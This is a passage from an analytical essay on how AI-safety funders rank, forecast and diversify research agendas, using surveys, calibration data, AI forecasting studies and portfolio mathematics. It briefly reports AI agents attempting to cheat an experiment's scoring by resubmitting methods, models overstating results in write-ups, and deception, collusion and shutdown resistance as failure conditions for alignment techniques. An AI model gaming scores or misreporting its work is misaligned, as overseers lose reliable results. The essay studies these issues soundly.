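Funders also have to compare agendas. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate research areas for importance and tractability, then multiplied the two averages to give each area a "promise" score of up to 25. The top area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25. Evaluations of whether models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons came second, and evaluations of deception and scheming third.

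Very few people decided this ranking. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 29 of 105 areas that had two or fewer ratings, and four of the top five had only three or four ratings on each scale. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it 3 instead of 5, it would have fallen to sixth place. Different experts rated different areas, so a high rank may partly reflect generous raters. The experts also chose areas they knew, so many probably rated their own field. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether they favoured it.

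Another problem is that the promise score multiplies ratings from a five-point scale of agreement, so the most important area can look at most five times as important as the least important one. If a few agendas matter hundreds of times more than the others, as some funders believe, the score can't reflect that, and a one-point difference in tractability can outweigh a huge difference in importance.

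The survey's appendix shows that the experts disagreed most in three areas, where their ratings varied more than random ratings would. Random ratings would have a variance of about 2.

| Area | Variance in importance | Variance in tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.63 | 2.97 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability | 2.95 | 2.17 |
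| Data centre security | 2.14 | 2.29 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for comparison | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Averages hide this kind of split. Twelve raters gave verifiable architectures an average importance of 3.92, which looks like mild approval, but the variance was so high that many must have given them top marks while several put them near the bottom. They ranked 45th for promise. A funder would do better to ask both sides for their reasons than to follow the ranking, because if the supporters are right, following it would mean missing an excellent opportunity.

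The areas with the most agreement were mainly evaluations and monitoring, where it is easy to picture what a successful project would produce. Experts may agree because these areas are more promising, or because the survey's two-year, $10 million budget suits these areas better than theoretical work.

### Valuing grants after the event

Judging a grant should be easier once the work is done. In 2022, Sempere asked six people who knew the field to estimate the relative value of nine grants that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had made four years earlier (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*). The grants included funding for AI policy research at Oxford and AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley.

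Most participants made two sets of estimates. In one they compared pairs of grants, and in the other they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave each estimate as a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. One person's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. For example, someone might value a grant at 10 to 100 with one method and at 500 to 1,000 with the other. Differences in expertise or values don't explain these gaps, because both ranges came from the same person.

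After an hour's discussion the final estimates mostly overlapped, but some ranges were so wide that overlap was easy. The ranges for one grant included 48 to 90, −16 to 54, and 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere took the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, and warned that social pressure could also have caused it. A separate group making its own estimates would be a better check.

He also estimated the Oxford grantee's effect on the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. He got a reduction of 0.081 percentage points, although the numbers he listed multiply to 0.16. When he replaced single numbers with ranges, the answer became 0.52. Breaking a judgment into steps lets others see the assumptions behind it, but small changes in the steps can change the result severalfold. Any scheme that rewards reviewers for identifying valuable grants would have to rely on judgments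 like these.

### Grantmakers forecasting their own grants

When Coefficient's staff recommend a grant, they can also add predictions such as "80% chance that we will want to renew this grant". Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. About half of those 743 came true.

| Forecast probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
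|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

The calibration is good except among near-certain predictions, where only five of eight came true. Eight is a small sample, but if each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, five or fewer would do so less than 1% of the time, so the overconfidence is probably real. The Brier score was 0.217, or 13% better than always forecasting the base rate. Prieto attributed this modest score to weak discrimination, and noted that staff make most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

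The grantmakers' forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't almost as well as medical researchers' forecasts of their own trial results. The AUC, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.71, compared with 0.76 for the researchers. But the events ranged from hiring two analysts to getting companies to promise to stop using caged hens. A grantmaker can know that a team will probably hire its analysts without knowing whether the team deserved the grant.

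The record has other weaknesses. The person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, mostly because staff score them when a grant comes up for renewal. Long-range forecasts were as accurate as short-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that looked hard. The figures also cover all of Coefficient's causes, including farm animals and global health, so they are weak evidence about alignment grants in particular. They appear to be the latest it has published, and its AI safety budget is now much larger.

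GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, found a similar pattern in the 198 of its 660 forecasts that had resolved (*Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 2024). Staff slightly overestimated the chances of events they thought likely and slightly underestimated the chances of events they thought unlikely. GiveWell also concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, as the trial investigators had been.

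### What improves judgment

The strongest case is for collecting several independent estimates, because the gain follows from simple arithmetic. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.23, as in the Norwegian data, four reviewers together have a reliability of 0.54. The next six add only 0.21, so extra reviewers are best kept for proposals close to the funding line. Reviewers should record their scores before they talk, so that the funder doesn't count the same opinion several times. Hesselberg and colleagues also found slightly less disagreement (about 6%) when reviewers had a duty to study the application in depth. The six minutes per proposal in TASTE would not have allowed that kind of study.

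The evidence for discussion is weaker. Discussion can correct misreadings, but it also makes people agree more for social reasons. Pier et al. (2017) had several panels discuss the same NIH applications. Members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, but the panels agreed less with each other. A persuasive member can move a whole panel, and another panel will have a different persuasive member. A funder can get some of the benefit of discussion by asking reviewers to exchange facts and reasons and then revise their scores privately. It should also keep the original scores, since a single agreed score hides how divided the panel was.

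Training can teach reviewers to use a scale consistently. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) showed a short video to public health professors, who then matched written summaries to NIH scores more accurately and consistently than professors who hadn't seen it. Such training might help with the problem Hamilton described, of reviewers giving different scores for the same weaknesses. But the professors were applying a scale to ready-made descriptions, not judging whether a project would succeed. Feedback made no clear difference when Doussau and colleagues' cancer specialists attempted that harder task.

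Five practice forecasts may be too few to learn from. A grantmaker who makes hundreds over several years can see where she is overconfident, and Coefficient gives its staff charts of their own records to help them do this. Prieto thought this kind of reflection was more likely to improve calibration than discrimination, which takes research into the particular project. Feedback therefore probably helps grantmakers choose between proposals less than spending more time on each one would.

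Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, so those who know more can stake more. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled results from markets on whether 103 published social science findings would replicate. The markets were right 73% of the time and the average of the participants' survey answers was right 71% of the time, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining opinions rather than from betting. GiveWell posted some of its questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with prizes for insightful comments.

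An alignment funder could use markets or surveys to forecast milestones and technical results, but could hardly use them to forecast an agenda's effect on the risk of catastrophe. When proposals are still rated about equally after several independent reviews, further review may not be worthwhile, which is one reason some funders choose among them by lottery.

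## AI models that predict or test research ideas

When human reviewers can't tell which of two proposals is better, a funder can also use an AI model to forecast how an experiment will turn out. For some ideas, the model can also run the experiment, and this is now sometimes cheap enough to make the forecast unnecessary.

### Predicting an experiment before anyone runs it

To get such a forecast, a researcher shows the model a problem, the current solution and its score, and a proposed change, then asks what the new score will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this for 288 ideas on eight machine-learning tasks, such as recognising dog breeds and predicting New York taxi fares. AI models proposed and implemented the ideas. One idea, averaging a text classifier's predictions with those of a second model, cut the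 error from 0.432 to 0.361. Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse, so the collection would include plenty of failures.

Five models then forecast the results of the 269 ideas that produced usable data. The main measure was *R*², the share of the variation in a model's forecasts that the actual results account for. The slope shows how much higher the forecasts were, on average, for each extra unit of actual improvement.

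| Model | *R*² | Slope | Right direction | Average actual change per unit forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so someone who always predicted no improvement would have been right about 57% of the time. All five models were right more often than that.

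A funder sees the forecast before the result, so it needs to know what improvement usually follows a given forecast. The last column gives this figure, which is *R*² divided by the slope. Ideas that Opus 5.5 expected to add one standard deviation to a score added about 0.8 on average, so its forecasts of large effects were slightly too large and need the same kind of shrinking as reviewers' estimates. Bansal and colleagues concluded that every model underestimates large effects. When an idea improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically forecast an improvement of only 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information will fall short in this way, because it can't tell in advance which ideas will have the largest effects, so the shortfall isn't a reason to scale the forecasts up.

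An *R*² of 0.49 is a correlation of 0.7, which is very useful for deciding what to run first. Suppose a team has 100 ideas and can test only ten. If forecasts and results follow bell curves, the ten with the highest forecasts would include the best idea about 70% of the time, compared with 10% for a random ten. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance would be about 30%.

Real proposals would probably be harder to rank. Applicants all expect their ideas to work, so a funder's list wouldn't include ideas designed to fail. The models also saw the exact code for each change, which no grant proposal contains, and the three best models did worse without it. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds, so its average is a poor guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar kind of project.

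Choosing between two ideas is closer to a funder's job. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. Without extra training, GPT-4.1 picked the better method about 52% of the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for searching older papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. The 52% may be better than it looks, because they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%.

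Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave each of 45 pairs to five of them. The majority chose correctly on 22 pairs, and the trained system on 29. That gap is small, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The test closest to a funder's problem used 33 pairs from unpublished projects. The system got 21 right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak.

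Neither study asked for probabilities, which a funder needs to decide how many projects to back. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read seven recent papers and propose 415 small follow-up experiments. For each one, the model set a threshold for the result and gave the probability of passing it. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, including those the proposer had ranked last. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, 20% better than the 0.240 from forecasting a base rate.

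A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the proposals, forecast about as well as the copy that had searched the literature and designed the experiments. Averaging the forecasts of six models improved the score to 0.179. So a funder may lose little accuracy by ignoring an AI applicant's own forecast and averaging several outside ones.

The proposers were less good at choosing among their experiments. Their favourite matched the one AI auditors later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but taking the first experiment the model wrote down did about as well as taking its favourite. Kanke had no human judges, so this modest result depends on AI opinions of what is valuable.

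The study also showed how much a forecast can depend on the wording of a milestone. Four of the proposals tested the same claim about language models, and AI reviewers rated all four results as supporting it. The three proposals that required a difference of 5 percentage points met their milestones, but the one that required 8 did not.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Researchers rarely stop after one experiment, so a better test of judgment is whether a model can choose a good series of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems, including one on making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. At least two human experts also attempted each problem with that agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one GPU, and the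 best human attempt set the standard.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently each model used the GPU:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needed for a score / GPU hours the model needed for it

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, mostly in salary. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

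Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a much less impressive result the same month. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the models' write-ups overstated their results.

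These results are compatible because TasteVal didn't require inventing new techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by novelty, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined existing techniques. Opus 5.5 beat the experts on tasks where combining existing techniques well and tuning them carefully was enough.

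The problems also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the multiplier for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* had no score like this to work towards. They did all the engineering for their two research questions in six days but made little progress towards answering them.

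TasteVal supplied the problem to work on, so it did not test a funder's main decision, which is choosing the problem. The closest evidence on that choice is Anthropic's TASTE test, where the best model agreed with safety researchers about which proposal was better only 60% of the time.

### Running the experiments instead of forecasting them

If a test is quick and cheap, a funder can try many ideas and keep the one that works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how Claude found fixes for ten alignment failures this way, and compares Claude's ideas with people's. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, such as sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes,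 and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It posted the result for the other copies to read and then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

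Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which Claude chose its own direction. The two sets reached similar scores. Claude could drop a human idea after a fair try, and all the runs drew on the same survey of earlier research, so the result shows only that starting from a human idea added little to what Claude could already find in the literature.

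The contest favored Claude because people submitted their ideas once and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, while Claude's winner was the best of about 150 attempts. If the human and automated ideas had been equally good on average, with the same spread, the best of 150 would beat the best of about four roughly 97% of the time, and would win on all seven failures about 82% of the time. Claude's win on all seven is therefore weak evidence that its typical idea was better than a person's. The optimizer's curse also inflates the winning score somewhat. Some agents tried to exploit noise in the scoring by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed.

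The scoring rule also penalized untested ideas heavily. A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark, so a zero on any benchmark made the whole score zero. An idea that achieved 60% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average is 40%. A researcher who could see that result might fix the problem in an afternoon. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero.

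Still, the improvements weren't just luck, since the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Being able to make 150 attempts is also a reason for a funder to pay for tests. At about $4 an hour for each copy of Claude, a 48-hour search by five copies costs about $960 in model fees, plus the GPUs. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

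This approach gets harder as experiments get longer. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and nobody could test hundreds of fixes for those. They propose training models to forecast which fixes will work, so researchers can run the long experiments only on the most promising ones.

### Forecasting a grant with and without the money

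To estimate a grant's counterfactual value, a donor needs the difference between two forecasts for the same project, one with the grant and one without it. The forecaster has to consider only what the money would change. Donors tend to fund good projects, so a forecaster who also takes the grant as evidence of quality may overestimate that difference.

In the summer of 2026, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool ran it on 18 AI safety proposals that were publicly seeking money. For each proposal, the tool forecast whether outsiders would commit substantial resources to a documented use of the project's new work by the end of 2028. It made separate forecasts for no grant, a partial grant and the full amount. The no-grant forecast allowed for other donors stepping in, so the increase in the forecast with a grant approximates the grant's counterfactual value. These four proposals show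 the range.

| Project | Outcome forecast | Full request | Chance with no grant | Chance with full grant | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, a campaign group | 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Abram Demski's mathematical research on agents | Two safety groups or researchers adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 |
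| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups or researchers adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| Timaeus, a research group | Two outside groups or researchers use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 |

Timaeus is the most likely of the four to succeed without the grant, but the tool expected the money to make the least difference to it. A donor who looked only at the chance of success would miss this. The partial forecasts can also help a donor decide how much to give. For example, ControlAI's first $250,000 accounted for 15 of its 31 points.

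The gains can't be used to rank the projects. AI Safety Camp gains 20 points per $100,000 and ControlAI about 3, but their outcomes are so different that a point for one may be worth far more than a point for the other. Use by outsiders also doesn't mean that a project has paid off. The tool didn't contact the applicants, so it could miss problems that a phone call would reveal.

The gain is also very hard to check because each project either gets the grant or doesn't, so one of its two forecasts can never be scored. A funder could check the average gain by randomly choosing which proposals to fund. Across all 18 proposals, the full grant raised the average forecast from 33% to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the funder would need about 180 proposals in each group and have to wait until the end of 2028.

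### Short experiments and long agendas

The successes above mostly involve experiments that take minutes or days and end in a score that everyone accepts. An agenda such as debate can run for years without producing such a score. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because many alignment failures already have public benchmarks. They contrasted these failures with work that is hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge.

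A model trained to forecast alignment agendas would have few clear outcomes to learn from. Wen and colleagues had 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results to train on. Alignment has at most a few dozen agendas old enough to judge, and people dispute the outcomes of even the best-known ones.

A funder can still use these tools on the short experiments within an agenda. For example, before backing a successor to sparse autoencoders, it could use an AI agent to compare the new tool's detection rate with that of a linear probe. A comparison with linear probes led Google DeepMind's team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. But such comparisons can't settle whether fully understanding a network would prevent a catastrophe.

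## Spreading money and researchers across agendas

A funder who can't tell which agenda will pay off can back several and hope that one does. This gives less protection if the agendas would fail for the same reasons.

The mathematics comes from investing. In 1952 the American economist Harry Markowitz showed how an investor could reduce a portfolio's variance, a measure of how widely its returns scatter around their average, without giving up average return. Suppose the investor divides the money equally among *n* shares, each with variance σ², and any two shares have a correlation of ρ. Then:

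variance of the portfolio = σ²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the investor buys more shares, but the second approaches ρσ². If the shares are independent (ρ = 0), a portfolio of 100 has 1% of the variance of a single share. If the correlation is 0.3, the portfolio has 31%, and buying another thousand shares would hardly reduce it.

Correlation matters just as much in research, but if one successful agenda would be enough, an alignment funder should mainly reduce the chance that all of them fail, rather than the variance, because extra successes are worth little. Suppose one portfolio produces either no successes or two, with equal probability, and another produces none 20% of the time, one 75% of the time and five 5% of the time. Both average one success and have a variance of 1, so Markowitz's method ranks them equally, even though the first is 2.5 times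 as likely to produce nothing.

### Ten agendas that share an assumption

If ten independent agendas each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of at least one success is 65%.

Now suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, such as that a model's dangerous goals leave readable traces in its internal activity, and that this assumption has an even chance of being true. If it is false, every agenda fails. If it is true, each has a 20% chance, which keeps the overall chance for each agenda at 10%. Then:

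chance of at least one success = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 45%

A reviewer who assessed the agendas one at a time would give the same ten forecasts in both cases. The correlation between any two agendas is only 0.11, which looks too small to matter.

Adding more agendas that depend on the same assumption cannot raise the chance that at least one succeeds above 50%. An eleventh would add 1.1 percentage points. An eleventh with the same 10% chance of success that didn't depend on the assumption would add 5.5 points, and an independent agenda with only a 2% chance would add 1.1. An unlikely agenda that could still work if the shared assumption is wrong can therefore be worth as much as a dependent one that is five times as likely to succeed.

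These calculations apply to all of the field's work, whoever pays for it. A small donor therefore doesn't need a varied portfolio of its own. If large funders have already backed ten agendas that rely on the same assumption, the donor may do the most good by putting all its money into one agenda that doesn't rely on it.

When every part of a plan must work, correlation between the parts raises the plan's chance of success. Safeguarded AI, for instance, needs its world model, its definition of safety and its proofs all to work. If each has a 60% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 22% if they are independent and 60% if they succeed or fail together. Correlation lowers the chance of success for substitutes, where any one would do. For three substitutes with the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94% if they are independent and 60% if they succeed or fail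 together.

The best use of a grant also depends on whether the projects must all succeed or are substitutes. Suppose two independent projects have an 80% and a 20% chance of success, and a grant would raise either chance by ten points. If both must succeed, their joint chance starts at 16%, and the grant would raise it to 24% if spent on the weaker project but only to 18% if spent on the stronger one. If either project would be enough, the chance that both fail also starts at 16%, and the grant would cut it to 8% if spent on the stronger project but only to 14% if spent on the weaker one. A funder should therefore look for the weakest part of a scheme like Safeguarded AI, but among substitutes the same improvement is worth most in the project already most likely to work.

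### The drug megafund

*Commercializing Biomedical Research Through Securitization Techniques* (Fernandez, Stein and Lo, 2012) proposed a "megafund" that would spread risk across a large number of drug projects and raise much of its money by selling bonds. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* explains that such a fund can divide its income into layers. The senior bonds carry little risk and suit ordinary investors, while the junior layers carry more risk and offer a higher return.

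*Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?* (Lo, 2021) gives a simplified example of a cancer drug that costs $200 million to develop, takes ten years and has a 5% chance of success. A success is worth $12.3 billion in the tenth year.

| | One project | 150 independent projects |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed | $200 million | $30 billion |
| Expected annual return | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| Standard deviation of annual return | 423.5% | 34.6% |
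| Chance of at least one success | 5% | over 99.9% |
| Chance of at least three successes | none | 98% |

Three successes would be worth $36.9 billion, so the fund could promise bondholders a large sum and nearly always pay it. *Financial engineering for good* describes more detailed simulations, with similar results, of funds that invested $5 billion to $15 billion in cancer drugs. Bondholders earned 5% to 8% a year with a low risk of default, and shareholders earned 8.9% to 11.4%.

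Lo's 98% chance of at least three successes assumes that the projects are independent, and even a very small correlation can lower it substantially. Suppose a shared factor, such as whether a theory of how tumours grow is correct, sets the success rate for all 150 projects at either 2% or 8%, with equal odds. The average is still 5%, and the correlation between any two projects is only about 0.02, but the chance of fewer than three successes rises from under 2% to 21%.

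*The Health of Nations Fund* reports that nobody has launched a pure megafund, although companies such as BridgeBio and Roivant have developed many drugs at once on similar principles. One possible reason it gives is that investors lack widely accepted measures of the risk and reward of drug projects. An alignment funder would find the risks of research agendas even harder to measure, because it has no base rate to start from.

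Lo's bond financing would not work for alignment research, since a successful agenda may earn nothing to repay bondholders. A funder could still back many projects, but there may not be enough distinct ones. The Shallow Review lists about 75 alignment agendas, half as many as Lo's 150 projects, and many of them are closely related and study the same kind of neural network.

### Alignment methods that could fail together

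Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to work out which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They started from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance of all ten failing at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

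Dung and Mai considered seven techniques. Three fit easily into the way companies train models today: human feedback, AI feedback (a second model rates answers against written principles) and weak-to-strong training. The others were debate and three approaches that need a short explanation:

- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.
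- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

They then judged which of seven conditions could defeat each technique.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
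|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start deceiving early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
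| Narrow training causes misbehaviour in unrelated areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking a piece of work is hardly easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same six conditions, and human feedback to five of those six. A developer who used all three would have much less protection than they might expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai want more research on whether developers can combine them. They also argue that funders should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. In the earlier example, the independent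 agenda with a 2% chance is the better choice for this reason.

Dung and Mai call the judgements in their table exploratory. They gave no probability for any condition, so a funder can't use the table to calculate a correlation. The table also conflicts with their text in places. For example, they write that systems trained by iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but they mark the technique as safe from both in the table. Scientist AI and iterated amplification may have few known weaknesses because researchers have had little chance to see them fail. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained by iterated amplification.

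A second safeguard helps only if a developer can use it alongside the first. Human feedback and representation engineering combine easily, but Scientist AI needs a new kind of system, and nobody knows whether it would fit with current training. Dung and Mai do see some value in keeping methods in reserve, though. For example, if models began to resist being switched off, developers would benefit from having a training method ready to make such resistance less likely.

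A funder could also look for shared assumptions in the Shallow Review, which labels many agendas as targeting an average, pessimistic or worst case, roughly how difficult a problem the researchers are preparing for. Four agendas have an estimated 100 or more full-time staff. Three target the average case: filters and monitors that run alongside a model, tests of what models can do, and deliberate attacks on current models. If alignment turns out to be much harder than average, all three could prove inadequate together. The fourth, reverse engineering of neural networks, targets the worst case.

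### When a funder should concentrate

Spreading money across too many agendas can leave each with too little to succeed. Suppose each agenda needs $5 million to hire a team and buy computing power, and has no chance of success with less. A funder that split $10 million into ten equal grants would then have no chance of a success. If it instead gave $5 million to each of two agendas, and each had an independent 10% chance, it would have a 19% chance of at least one success.

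Another argument for concentration is that a few agendas may hold most of the value, but its strength depends on how quickly returns diminish and how well the funder can pick agendas. Suppose one of 20 agendas is worth 100 with full funding and the rest are worth nothing. If value rises in proportion to money, splitting the budget evenly yields 5. Putting the whole budget into one agenda yields more on average if the funder has better than a 5% chance of picking the right one, so even slight skill favours concentration. But if value rises with the square root of the money, as it might when the first few researchers make the easiest discoveries, an even split yields about 22. The funder would then need better than a 22% chance of picking the right agenda, more than four times the chance from a random pick.

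Spreading money across agendas also means backing some that look worse. The loss in quality depends on how well the funder can forecast. In the earlier model of 20 proposals, when forecasts had a correlation of 0.3 with true value, the top-ranked proposal had an average true value 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the top five averaged 0.36. With a correlation of 0.9, the average fell from 1.68 for the top proposal to 1.09 for the top five, a loss almost three times as large. Funders with weak forecasts therefore give up fairly little quality by spreading their money. Some add variety by choosing partly at random among good proposals.

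### Problems of unknown difficulty

A funder that backs several agendas still has to decide how much to give each. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* covers how to set priorities when we have very little idea of our chances of success, as with building an economical fusion reactor. If we don't know even roughly how much effort a problem needs, it is reasonable to treat each doubling of effort as equally likely to be the one that solves it.

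For example, suppose an agenda will succeed at a total cost somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, and each tenfold range within those limits is equally likely. If researchers have spent $10 million without success, the next $10 million has a 15% chance of being enough:

log(20/10) / log(1,000/10) = 0.15

If funders have already spent $100 million on an agenda, the next $10 million has only about a 4% chance of producing a success. The agenda is closer to its maximum possible cost, but $10 million is now a much smaller fraction of the total spent.

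The same reasoning works for a whole field. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Part 4*, of a series on such problems, argued that when a field contains many different one-off problems, its returns grow with the logarithm of the resources spent. He cited drug approvals and the history of research progress, among other evidence. As a formula:

total benefit = *a* × log(money spent)

Here *a* measures how valuable the work is. The benefit of one more dollar is then proportional to *a* divided by the money already spent. A funder does best when the last dollar brings the same benefit on every agenda, which means dividing the budget in proportion to *a*. If three agendas have *a* values of 5, 3 and 2, a $10 million budget should be split into $5 million, $3 million and $2 million, even though the first agenda is the best.

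This rule strongly favours neglected work. The Shallow Review estimates that 100 to 200 full-time staff work on reverse engineering neural networks and 1 to 10 on Scientist AI. If the true figures are 150 and 5, and the agendas are equally valuable, adding one person to Scientist AI does as much good as adding 30 to reverse engineering.

Cotton-Barratt's argument may not apply to a single agenda, because it covers fields with many separate problems and an agenda may depend on one idea. The formula also makes the first dollar spent on an agenda enormously valuable, which can't be right if a team needs $5 million to do anything useful. And an agenda may have only five researchers because others found a flaw in it, in which case its *a* is low. Before funding a neglected agenda, a funder should ask researchers who decided against working on it for their reasons.

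### Dividing researchers between agendas

Researchers choose what to work on partly for their own reasons, and the best choice for each may be bad for the field. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrates this with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-rays or by building models through guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give an individual chemist a better chance, so they all use them. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

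Kitcher, a philosopher of science, described each method by a function that gives its chance of success when *n* people work on it. Suppose two alignment agendas have these chances:

stronger agenda: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

weaker agenda: 0.3 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ)

The table shows the chance that at least one of two agendas succeeds for different splits of ten researchers, under three assumptions about how the agendas are related. Each researcher added to an agenda closes a fifth of the remaining gap between its chance of success and its maximum chance, which is 50% for the stronger agenda and 30% for the weaker.

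| Researchers on the stronger and weaker agendas | The two never both succeed | Independent | The weaker succeeds only if the stronger does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 45% | 44.6% | 45% |
| 8 and 2 | 52% | 47.9% | 42% |
| 7 and 3 | 54% | 48.4% | 40% |
| 6 and 4 | 55% | 48.1% | 37% |
| 5 and 5 | 54% | 47.0% | 34% |

If the agendas are independent, the best split is seven and three, which gives a 48% chance of success, compared with 45% if everyone joins the stronger agenda. The exact split hardly matters, since every split from eight and two to five and five gives at least 47%. To simplify his algebra, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, which makes splitting look better. If the weaker agenda can succeed only when the stronger one does, any split is worse than putting everyone on the stronger agenda.

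Splitting also stops being worthwhile when one agenda is much weaker than the other. If the agendas are independent and the weaker one's maximum is below about 12% instead of 30%, it is better to put all ten researchers on the stronger one.

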